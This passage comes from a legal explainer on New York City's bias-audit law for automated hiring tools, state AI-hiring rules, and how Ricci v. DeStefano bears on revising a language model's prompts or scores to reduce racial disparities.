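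The EEOC's withdrawn guidance applied federal law to software that merely informs a decision, so a model could be covered by Title VII but not by the city's law. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found industry lobbying helped shape the city's definition.

### The two formulas

If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates selection rates and the usual impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. In DCWP's worked example, a résumé screener advances 48% of men and 47% of women, for a ratio of 0.98. The lowest ratio by race is 0.84, for Black applicants. The only ratio below 0.80 is in the combined figures, for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advance. The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, including this one, but the published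 summary must still give the category's numbers.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample. A group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above that median, and its impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring group. Auditors can apply the median to any scoring tool without knowing how employers use the scores, but few employers interview half of their applicants, so the median may not match the cutoff they use.

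Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 in each group score above the overall median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them come from group A, the selection rates are 7% and 3%. The ratio at that cutoff is 0.43, and the gap between the two rates is about 4.1 standard errors.

This can happen when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same midpoint, but group A's are about 27% more spread out, the results are roughly as follows.

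| Applicants who advance | From group A | From group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the median | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Top 500 | 276 | 224 | 0.81 |
| Top 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.43 |
| Top 20 | 17 | 3 | 0.18 |

The opposite error can also occur, where the ratio at the median is poor but the people the employer interviews are evenly split between groups.

Ties cause a further problem when a language model gives whole-number scores. If the model gives 60% of applicants an 8 out of 10 and another 15% a 9 or 10, the median is 8, and only the top 15% score above it. The audit then groups an 8 with the lower scores, even if the employer interviews everyone who scores an 8.

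### What the audit leaves out

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In DCWP's second example, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool.

The audit covers only the race, ethnicity and sex categories of the EEO-1 report, so a tool that rejected everyone over 60 could still have perfect impact ratios. When the Council passed the bill, Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected in Fortune that it left out age and disability, where bias is harder to detect. Age was the issue in the iTutorGroup case and is the basis of the collective action against Workday.

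The auditor also does not have to check whether the scores predict good work. A tool that assigned scores at random would be useless to the employer, but it would produce ratios close to 1.00 in a large pool. The auditor does not have to look for a less discriminatory alternative either, such as a different prompt. The required figures are therefore relevant only to the first stage of a disparate impact case, establishing whether a gap exists. Surface alignment does not affect these figures, because they are calculated from who advanced or scored well, not from what the model refused to do.

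### Pooled data, test data and missing data

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on other companies' records only if it has never used the tool or has given the auditor its own records. The rule sets no minimum for an employer's share of the total, so one that contributes 200 records to a pool of 200,000 can post the pooled result as its own audit. That result may hide a gap in the employer's own hiring, as pymetrics's pooled figures did for some positions.

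Pooling employers' data works especially poorly for language models because employers may use the same model with different prompts, and the prompt can change the size of a gap between groups, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's tests. The rule also does not specify whether rewriting the prompt or updating the model creates a new tool that needs its own audit.

An employer may use test data, defined as anything other than historical data, if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. It must explain why it did so and how it obtained the data. Of the 44 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 16% used test data. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another every group had the same selection rate. The definition seems broad enough to include résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. If so,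 a model could get a published ratio of 1.00 just by ignoring names.

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the ratios exclude them. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this exclusion could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. DCWP's first example has 250 unknown applicants, and 170 of its 390 Black applicants advance. If all 250 were Black and none advanced, the rate would be 170 of 640, and the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If all 250 advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

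Under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic, 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.80. If the unknown applicants have the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure is 28%. Race or sex data was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several.

### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023 they checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They looked at company websites and at LinkedIn and Indeed, but did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had collected 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in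 New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to them, 23 said the law did not apply. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

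Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, since their lawyers may well decide that a city fine is a smaller risk than giving a claimant evidence. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80, but in a companion study by Groves and colleagues, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The published results are therefore probably more favourable than those of audits overall.

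Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits in reports from 31 organisations, published up to early November 2024. In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. This conflicts less with the Cornell study's result than it seems to, because the 13 distinct reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, so a small share of low ratios could affect many reports. In 41% of the sets of results with a ratio below 0.80, a non-White group's rate was below four-fifths of the White rate. The other sets showed no clear pattern. The law requires an audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023.

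### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. (Both work for DCI, a firm that sells such audits.)

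The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All of them had therefore at least tried to comply, and employers that had posted nothing were excluded. This makes the review better evidence of weak supervision than of how common violations are.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, few applicants would know to complain, because they wouldn't learn about a tool that an employer illegally failed to disclose.

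DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the complaint system, monitor the yearly deadline and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified.

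### What the city has done since

The audit rule does not appear to have changed in 2026. DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* showed no amendment in August, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) mentions none in its account of the law that month. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes a plan to amend the chapter of city rules that contains the audit rule, but that chapter also contains the general consumer protection rules, so the plan may not concern hiring.

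Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has run the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note from November, reports that DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The note advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine has stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), but the city does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144 by early December 2026.

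The Council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with its own complaints portal (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 919*, 2026). Neither measure changes the audit or the definition of a covered tool.

### The case for a first step

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls Local Law 144 the first law of its kind in the nation. Its defenders can point out that its faults are visible because it made employers publish audit results. Gerchick and colleagues would otherwise have had no audits to criticise. The law also created demand for auditors and gave other lawmakers a model to build on. Cunningham and Witt trace part of a new Connecticut law to it, although Connecticut chose notices over mandatory audits.

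The law may have changed employers' behaviour even without fines. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using these tools. Human recruiters also discriminate, so whether applicants benefited depends on how those employers now select candidates.

The critics' best reply is that a weak audit can do harm by reassuring people. One auditor said tools had "passed" even though most of the applicants' demographic data were missing. But Gerchick and colleagues propose several fairly simple remedies, such as a central public register and figures for every possible cutoff. The definition would be harder to fix, because any test based on how much weight an employer gives a score depends on facts only the employer knows.

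The federal retreat makes the city's law more valuable but also threatens it. If the EEOC abolishes the EEO-1, as it has proposed, the city may have to write its own list of race and sex categories for the audit.

### What a published audit can do in court

The notice may help a claimant more than the ratios do. She learns from it that the employer uses a tool and which characteristics the tool assesses, so she can begin to identify the "particular practice" she must challenge.

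The audit summary is also evidence an applicant can read before suing, and the employer cannot claim privilege over it once it is on a public website. Because the summary includes the number of applicants in each group, she can test for statistical significance even though the rule does not require it. In DCWP's first example, the tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap between them is about 2.6 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

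The employer can answer that most of the data came from other companies, that the pool mixed different jobs, or that it included unqualified people. These objections are strong, so the audit summary is more useful for getting a complaint past a motion to dismiss than for winning at trial.

A good audit result gives the employer limited protection. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish audits, and a claimant can reply that a ratio of 1.00 at the median is no evidence about the 100 people who got interviews. If the published ratio is poor, continuing to use the tool does not prove intent, because Judge Lin held in *Mobley* that knowledge of an effect is not enough. But the employer would struggle to claim that it did not know about the gap, and it would still need evidence from outside the audit to prove business necessity.

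An employer would learn much more if it calculated the ratio separately for each job, at the cutoff it uses. The city does not require that calculation, and lawyers have a reason to keep it confidential. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside counsel carry out a privileged review of their existing audits, which could keep the more informative figures confidential while only the pooled ones are public.

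## State laws and the weight they give to bias testing

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit but no particular result. An employer whose model ranks some groups of applicants lower than others therefore faces more legal risk under state law. California, Illinois, New Jersey, Texas and Colorado have all adopted rules that cover AI in hiring, but they differ on whether an unequal effect is enough for liability and whether bias testing helps an employer's defence.

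Suppose an employer ranks résumés with a language model that refuses openly biased requests. The employer has never checked the model's outcomes, and one racial group's impact ratio is 0.73. The employer's position would be roughly as follows.

| State | Is the unequal effect enough? | Who can bring a case? | Is the vendor covered? | Does testing count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, unless the employer proves business necessity | Applicants and the state | Yes, if it acts as the employer's agent | Yes, and so does its absence |
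| Illinois | Probably | Applicants and the state | Unclear | No special rule |
| New Jersey | Yes, unless the employer proves business necessity | Applicants, the state and some organisations | The employer must take reasonable steps to check its system | Partly |
| Texas | Not under the AI act | Only the attorney general under the AI act | Yes, if it intends to discriminate | Yes, if it uncovers the violation |
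| Colorado, from January 2027 | Probably, under an older law | The attorney general for missing notices, applicants for discrimination | Yes, for intended uses | No special rule |

### Where an unequal effect can be enough

California's rules, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to any computer process that makes a hiring decision or helps a person make one. They apply no matter how much weight the employer gives the output, so they cover some rankings that New York City's law does not. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) allows a neutral system with an adverse impact only if the system is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

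The California rules take their definition of adverse impact from the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, and New Jersey's rules also incorporate the Guidelines. Even if the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines, as it plans to, the four-fifths rule will probably remain in use in both states.

The employer in the example has never studied whether its ranking is related to the job, but it would have to prove that it is. The employer might cite the model's refusals to follow biased instructions, but these are at most an internal safeguard, and California keeps the entire screening process open to review regardless of such safeguards.

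New Jersey's rules took effect on 15 December 2025. For hiring, they follow the same three steps as Title VII. A claimant must bring empirical evidence, such as selection rates by sex, and knowing women who were turned down is not enough. Business groups wanted the rules to require a significant disparity. In its *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights declined to set any threshold, because employers might treat a threshold as the amount of discrimination the law allows. A selection-rate ratio of 0.85 could therefore lead to liability too.

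The Division also removed the words "equally effective" from its description of a less discriminatory alternative. The alternative must still serve the employer's purpose, but it can cost somewhat more or take more work. A revised prompt that narrows the gap but takes recruiters longer to use might meet this standard but would probably fail the stricter one in the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion.

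The rules are stricter for mortgages and other housing finance, where the lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Bankers objected that this requires proving a negative, and asked that lenders only have to search for alternatives. The Division replied that lenders usually have the relevant information, and that a search can be part of their proof but can't replace it. It also refused to exempt lenders that comply with federal fair lending law. The bankers' objection has some merit when a lender uses a language model, because no lender can try every possible prompt. A court would probably ask whether the lender had tried the obvious ones.

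An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group. The amendment does not specify how large the effect must be or mention business necessity. A claimant could argue that the ratio of 0.73 is a violation in itself. The employer could answer that "discrimination" has an established legal meaning, which includes the usual defences.

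The Illinois amendment also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Most résumés include an address, so an employer that gives the model whole résumés will usually give it zip codes too. A claimant might struggle to prove that the model used them as a proxy, but the employer could avoid the dispute by removing addresses first. Employers must also tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. The state proposed detailed rules for these notices in May 2026 and withdrew them on 2 June, according to Epstein Becker Green (2026).

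### Texas and the question of intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate. An unequal effect does not by itself show that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

The employer in the example would almost certainly be safe under this act, and the model's refusals would help its defense because they suggest that nobody intended to discriminate. The ratio could still matter alongside other evidence. If a manager had emailed a colleague asking for a prompt that would screen out members of one group, the ratio would show that the prompt had worked.

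But the AI act did not repeal chapter 21 of the Texas Labor Code, the state's general employment discrimination statute. Chapter 21 has its own disparate impact provision, similar to Title VII's. Rejected applicants can sue under it, so an employer that reads only the AI act could badly underestimate its risk.

### What is in force in Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which never took effect, would have required employers and lenders to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the risks of their systems. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the language model Grok, sued to block the law in *xAI v. Weiser*, and the U.S. Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. Colorado's attorney general then joined xAI and the department in asking for a pause, and a federal court suspended enforcement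 on 27 April.

On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 neither act governs hiring or lending. The state published draft regulations in August. Once the regulations are final, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction, and the case could delay the new act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

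The replacement drops the duty of care and the risk assessments. It covers tools whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result, for instance by ranking people. Employers and lenders must tell people that they use such a tool and must describe its role within 30 days of a rejection. A lender whose federal denial notice already contains this information does not have to send another notice.

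A rejected applicant can also ask for review by a trained person who has authority to overrule the tool and "does not default to the system output". Most participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues would have failed that standard. However, the employer has to offer a review only where it is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give violators 60 days to correct the violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post.

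None of these duties concerns outcomes, so the employer in the example could send every notice on time and still have a ratio of 0.73. The greater risk comes from the older Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, which courts generally interpret in line with Title VII. Applicants can still sue under it, and complying with the new act is not a defence.

### Sharing liability with the vendor

In California, an agent that performs traditional employer functions, such as screening applicants, counts as an employer itself, even if software does the work. The rule matches Judge Lin's reasoning about Workday and would probably cover a vendor that runs a ranking service for employers. Coverage is less certain for a company that only develops the underlying model. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reported that the council left the extent of developers'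 liability to the legislature.

Colorado's new act is more definite about developer liability. A developer can be liable for discrimination only to the extent that the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed, documented or agreed to by contract. The seller of a résumé-ranking product can therefore be liable when an employer uses it to rank applicants. If a recruiter screens résumés with a general chatbot whose terms forbid hiring decisions, the chatbot's developer is probably not liable.

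If both companies are at fault, the court must divide responsibility between them. They cannot avoid this by contract, because the act voids any clause that makes one company pay for the other's discrimination. Insurance is still allowed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) urges companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

### What testing is worth

California's rules make both "anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts" and the lack of them relevant to any discrimination claim or defence. A court can consider the quality, recency and scope of the tests, their results and how the employer responded. CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* notes that employers are not required to test. The title of Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* reflects the opposing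 view that not testing is too risky for employers.

Testing should not be a complete defence to a disparate impact claim, because good intentions do not justify a gap. But it can help an employer prove its case, such as when a trial of several prompts shows that none narrows the gap without ranking candidates less accurately. The employer in the example has no such evidence, and in California the claimant can also cite the employer's failure to test.

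The quality of a test matters because some tests are almost impossible to fail. An employer could send the model 500 openly biased requests and record 500 refusals. A name-swap test can also miss a large gap, as in the earlier example of unbroken employment records. A useful test would compare the selection rates of real applicants across groups at the cutoff the employer uses.

California employers must keep the data needed for such a comparison. They must record applicants' race, sex and national origin, and keep a system's inputs and results for four years. They must also keep data used to customise the system, which arguably includes the prompt. A claimant's expert could therefore run a test the employer failed to run, even if the EEOC abolishes the federal record-keeping rules.

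If an employer tests through its lawyers and keeps the results privileged, as Workday has, it generally cannot use them in its defence. In a California court, it may then look much like an employer that never tested.

New Jersey came close to making testing a full defence. The proposed rules gave an example of an employer that bought a skewed selection algorithm from a technology company. The employer would have been liable unless it had taken reasonable steps, before using the algorithm, to ensure that there would be no disparate impact. The Division deleted this example from the final rules. Employers must still take reasonable steps to ensure that a vendor's system complies with the law, but the rules no longer imply that those steps will excuse a disparate impact. Boudjalis (2026), in *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*, adds that the Division's later guidance holds employers responsible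 for the tools they use, regardless of who developed them. An employer that relied on a language model's refusals probably would not have taken reasonable steps, because refusals are not evidence of outcomes.

The Texas act gives a defence to a company that discovers a violation through its own testing. But a violation requires intent, so the defence will rarely matter to an employer whose disparity is accidental. Illinois and Colorado have no special rule on bias testing, which leaves courts to treat it like any other evidence. Connecticut has followed California with a law under which courts may consider anti-bias testing, but an employer cannot defend itself by blaming the software. The law's hiring provisions take full effect in October 2027.

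### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. An executive order cannot override a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to block these laws. National Law Review describes the Justice Department's intervention in *xAI v. Weiser* as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department argued that Colorado's original act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it "compels discrimination".

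That argument now matters much less in Colorado, because the new act contains no duty to prevent unequal effects. It is a more serious threat to the rules in California, New Jersey and Illinois, because the guarantee of equal protection binds states as well as the federal government. An employer sued in New Jersey could also use arguments from the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion, although it does not bind state agencies or courts.

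Business groups had already told New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights that its rules would push employers to consider race to even out their figures. The Division answered that an employer can still defend a practice that serves a legitimate need, and the same answer applies to the June opinion.

Some state attorneys general had made their position clear before the opinion appeared. New Jersey's attorney general called the state's disparate impact rules the most comprehensive in the country. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD* (2025) notes that the federal government was reconsidering disparate impact at the time. The Division wrote that state law protects residents "independent of changes in Federal law". The Connecticut attorney general's office issued a memo in February 2026 applying the state's existing discrimination laws to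 AI in hiring, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Massachusetts had already used existing law to reach a settlement with the student lender Earnest.

Congress could override the states more directly. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving generally applicable laws. That distinction would favour New Jersey's rules, which cover every kind of practice, over the Illinois amendment, which singles out AI. A narrower bipartisan draft bill, released in June, would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but leave them free to regulate how employers use AI. Epstein Becker Green expect existing state laws on AI in employment to survive if Congress passes the draft as written.

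## Ricci v. DeStefano: what an employer may do on finding a skew

An employer that tests its language model, as California's rules encourage, may find that the model ranks one racial group below another. If the employer leaves the gap alone, it risks a disparate impact claim. If it makes a change to help the lower-ranked group, applicants from the other group may claim disparate treatment. The leading decision on this dilemma is the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which concerned two promotion exams in the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut.

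### The New Haven exams

In late 2003, 118 firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a testing company $100,000 to write them. The company's staff interviewed officers, rode along with them and surveyed most of the department's senior ranks to learn what the jobs required. At every stage they included extra minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favour White candidates. White candidates still passed at much higher rates than minority candidates.

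| Exam | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 1.00 |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | 1.00 |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

The minority groups' ratios are all well below 0.80, although the groups were small. On the captain exam, the gap between White and Black pass rates is only about 1.3 standard errors. Rank mattered more than passing, because the city charter required New Haven to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers. No Black candidate ranked high enough for any of the 15 open posts.

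Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city's civil service board split 2-2, so the results never took effect. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen White and one Hispanic, then sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, has dyslexia and had paid a neighbour to read the study materials onto tape. He said he had studied for 8 to 13 hours a day.

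### A strong basis in evidence

The Court ruled for the firefighters, five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy began from the premise that the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were White. That was a decision based on race, however good the motive, so the city needed a legal justification.

The firefighters argued that avoiding disparate impact could never excuse a race-based decision, or could do so only if the employer was actually breaking the law. Kennedy thought the first rule would ignore half of the statute. The second would bring voluntary compliance almost to a halt, because employers rarely know for certain that a practice is illegal. The city argued that a good-faith belief should be enough. Kennedy replied that employers would then discard sound tests at the slightest hint of a disparity, which would amount to a quota system. He borrowed a middle standard from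 the Court's constitutional cases. An employer may take a race-based step to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

A statistical gap alone does not meet this standard, even if it is large enough for a prima facie case, because the employer might still prove business necessity. The employer needs strong evidence that the test is not job related, or that the employer would be refusing an equally valid alternative with less impact. New Haven had no strong evidence of either. It had never asked for the technical report on the exams that its contract provided for. One witness had suggested counting the oral exam for 70% of the score instead of 40%, which would have brought three Black candidates into contention, but nobody had shown that this weighting would identify good officers equally well.

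Justice Scalia joined the majority but wrote separately that the Court had only postponed deciding whether disparate impact law is constitutional. The Constitution forbids the federal government to discriminate by race, so in his view it must also forbid laws that make employers do so. Yet Title VII requires employers to act on the racial results of their practices whenever they would otherwise commit a disparate impact violation. Although the statute imposes no quotas, he wrote that an employer who designed its hiring practices to produce a racial balance would still be discriminating, "just one step up the chain." He considered whether the law could be justified as a tool for detecting hidden intent, the approach the Office of Legal Counsel adopted in June 2026, but he doubted that this fitted a statute with no good-faith defence.

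### Keeping the model

Suppose an employer runs a language model on old applications from 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants. The model would advance 300 White applicants and 220 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.73.

The employer does not have to abandon the model on that evidence alone. The Supreme Court said that New Haven had to take "a hard look" at its exams because of its figures, and an employer with a ratio of 0.73 should do the same. If a careful study shows that the model's scores predict good work, the employer can defend the model, and dropping it for racial reasons might be unlawful. The Court also suggested that New Haven could have answered a later disparate impact suit by arguing that it would have been liable for discarding the exams.

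Few employers have a study like New Haven's for a general-purpose model. An employer without one would struggle to claim that disparate treatment law forced it to keep using the model, because the lack of validation would have been a good reason to stop.

An employer might keep the model and make up the difference later, for instance by interviewing more of the Black applicants who get through the ranking. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that this is not a defence. A Connecticut agency used a written exam as the first step in choosing supervisors. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 White candidates, a ratio of 0.68. About a month before trial, the state promoted 11 of the Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the White candidates (13.5%).

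Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence, but the Court disagreed by five votes to four. Title VII protects each individual's chance to compete, so the state's generous treatment of others of the same race was no defence against claims by people who had failed the exam. By the same reasoning, an applicant whom a model ranks 900th can challenge the ranking even if the employer's new hires are racially balanced. An employer that balances the later step also risks disparate treatment claims from White applicants who lose interviews as a result.

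### Changing the prompt or the model before use

An employer is safest acting before the model has scored any live applicants. Kennedy wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design the test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

Suppose the employer finds that the model gives extra credit for an unbroken employment record. It revises the prompt to tell the model to ignore gaps between jobs, and on the same old applications the model now advances 275 White and 245 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.89. The new prompt treats every applicant alike, and nobody loses a place on a shortlist, because the employer decided on those applications long ago. This closely resembles the design stage that Kennedy described. An employer that hires year-round can test and revise its prompt in the same way between vacancies.

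Some changes are harder to defend even at this stage. An instruction to favour Black applicants in close cases would make race a factor in each decision, even if it were written in advance. A neutral change also carries some risk if the employer adopts it for its racial effect. Banks and colleagues point to a 2024 dissent in which Justice Samuel Alito argued that even a race-neutral admissions policy can be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter a school's racial make-up. The Court has not adopted that view, which is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's passage on test design. An employer would still be wise to record why employment gaps are a poor guide to performance in the job, as well as how the change affected the ratio.

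### Changing course after applicants have been scored

The employer might instead skip the trial run, score 2,000 current applicants, see the ratio of 0.73 and want to run the revised prompt on the same people. At least 25 White applicants on the first shortlist would then lose their places, which would put them in much the same position as the New Haven firefighters.

Their lawyers would need evidence that the employer made the change because of race, and an email about the ratio might supply it. The employer would then have to show a strong basis in evidence. Its basis could well be stronger than New Haven's if no study connects the model's scores with job performance and the revised prompt identifies good candidates at least as accurately. It should gather this evidence before it reruns the model. An employer that, like New Haven, never asked for its vendor's validation report would be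 in a weak position.

The employer could also argue that *Ricci* depended on the months the firefighters had spent studying. An applicant who uploads a résumé has put in much less effort and may not know that a model scored it. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that courts might read the decision narrowly for this reason. The argument has some force, but Kennedy treated the firefighters' sacrifices as making the injury "all the more severe", not as the reason it was unlawful.

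An employer has more freedom if it reruns the model for a reason unrelated to race. If it finds that the ranking depends on the order of the résumés in the prompt, it can discard the ranking as defective. *Ricci* restricts race-based decisions and does not require an employer to keep a defective tool, but the defect must be the employer's actual reason for discarding the ranking.

### Adjusting scores by race

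Federal law forbids the two simplest corrections, adding half a point to every Black applicant's score and setting a lower cutoff for Black applicants. Under section 2000e-2(l) of title 42, which Congress added in 1991, an employer may not take race, color, religion, sex or national origin into account to adjust people's scores on job-related tests, set them different cutoffs or change their results in any other way.

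The Supreme Court applied this ban broadly in *Ricci*. New Haven had once used "banding", which rounded scores to whole numbers and treated equal scores as ties. Banding would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible for the open posts. It rounds everyone's score the same way, but the Court said that adopting it after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have broken the ban. Connecticut had apparently lowered the pass mark in *Teal* to reduce the exam's disparate impact. Today, an employer that lowered a model's cutoff for everyone after seeing the racial results would face the same objection.

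An employer might reply that a model's rating of a résumé is not a "test". Even if a court agreed, openly adding points by race would still be disparate treatment. Adding points for names typical of one racial group is hardly safer, because it uses the name as a proxy for race.

Karvonen and Marks made an adjustment inside their models that moved every résumé to the same midpoint between racial groups. This adjustment is harder to classify, since nobody looks up an applicant's race or adds points to one group's scores. A vendor that built it into a model before selling the model could fairly call it design, but an employer that switched it on to correct poor results would be doing something close to banding.

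### Is race-aware correction discrimination?

*Ricci* did not involve an algorithm, and scholars disagree about how its reasoning applies to one. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) asks whether, in a promotion decision much like New Haven's, an algorithm may legally use candidates' race to counteract a disparity it would otherwise produce. Courts had not yet addressed the question when the article appeared, and the answer was unclear.

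Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, predict that courts will probably treat most methods of correcting algorithmic bias as affirmative action. They do not think ignoring race or sex is the solution, and Ho told Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, that doing so is often a much worse approach. The institute gives the example of an Amazon résumé model that did not distinguish men from women. The model learned that the company had hired very few engineers from women's colleges, and it marked down applications that mentioned one.

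Ho and Xiang look for a legal basis for correcting biased models in cases about government contracts, where courts have long allowed some explicit preferences by race and gender. They want developers to tailor each correction to a specific cause of bias. For the Amazon model, that might mean removing the penalty for women's colleges instead of raising every woman's score.

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, objects to calling the correction of a biased algorithm affirmative action. The label implies that the correction is a form of discrimination and so needs a strong justification. It also implies that the uncorrected algorithm was a neutral measure of merit, although its developers had already chosen the data and the goal. In Kim's view, taking race into account to remove bias from a model does not in itself classify anyone by race.

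Kim's argument is persuasive for changes made before a model is used. If the first version of a prompt rewarded unbroken employment for no good reason, White applicants had no right to the advantage it gave them. The argument is weaker once applicants have their scores, because *Ricci* protected people's results even though the city could have chosen a different exam at the start. The argument also doesn't help an employer that feeds each applicant's race into the model to decide who advances.

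### What *Callais* may change

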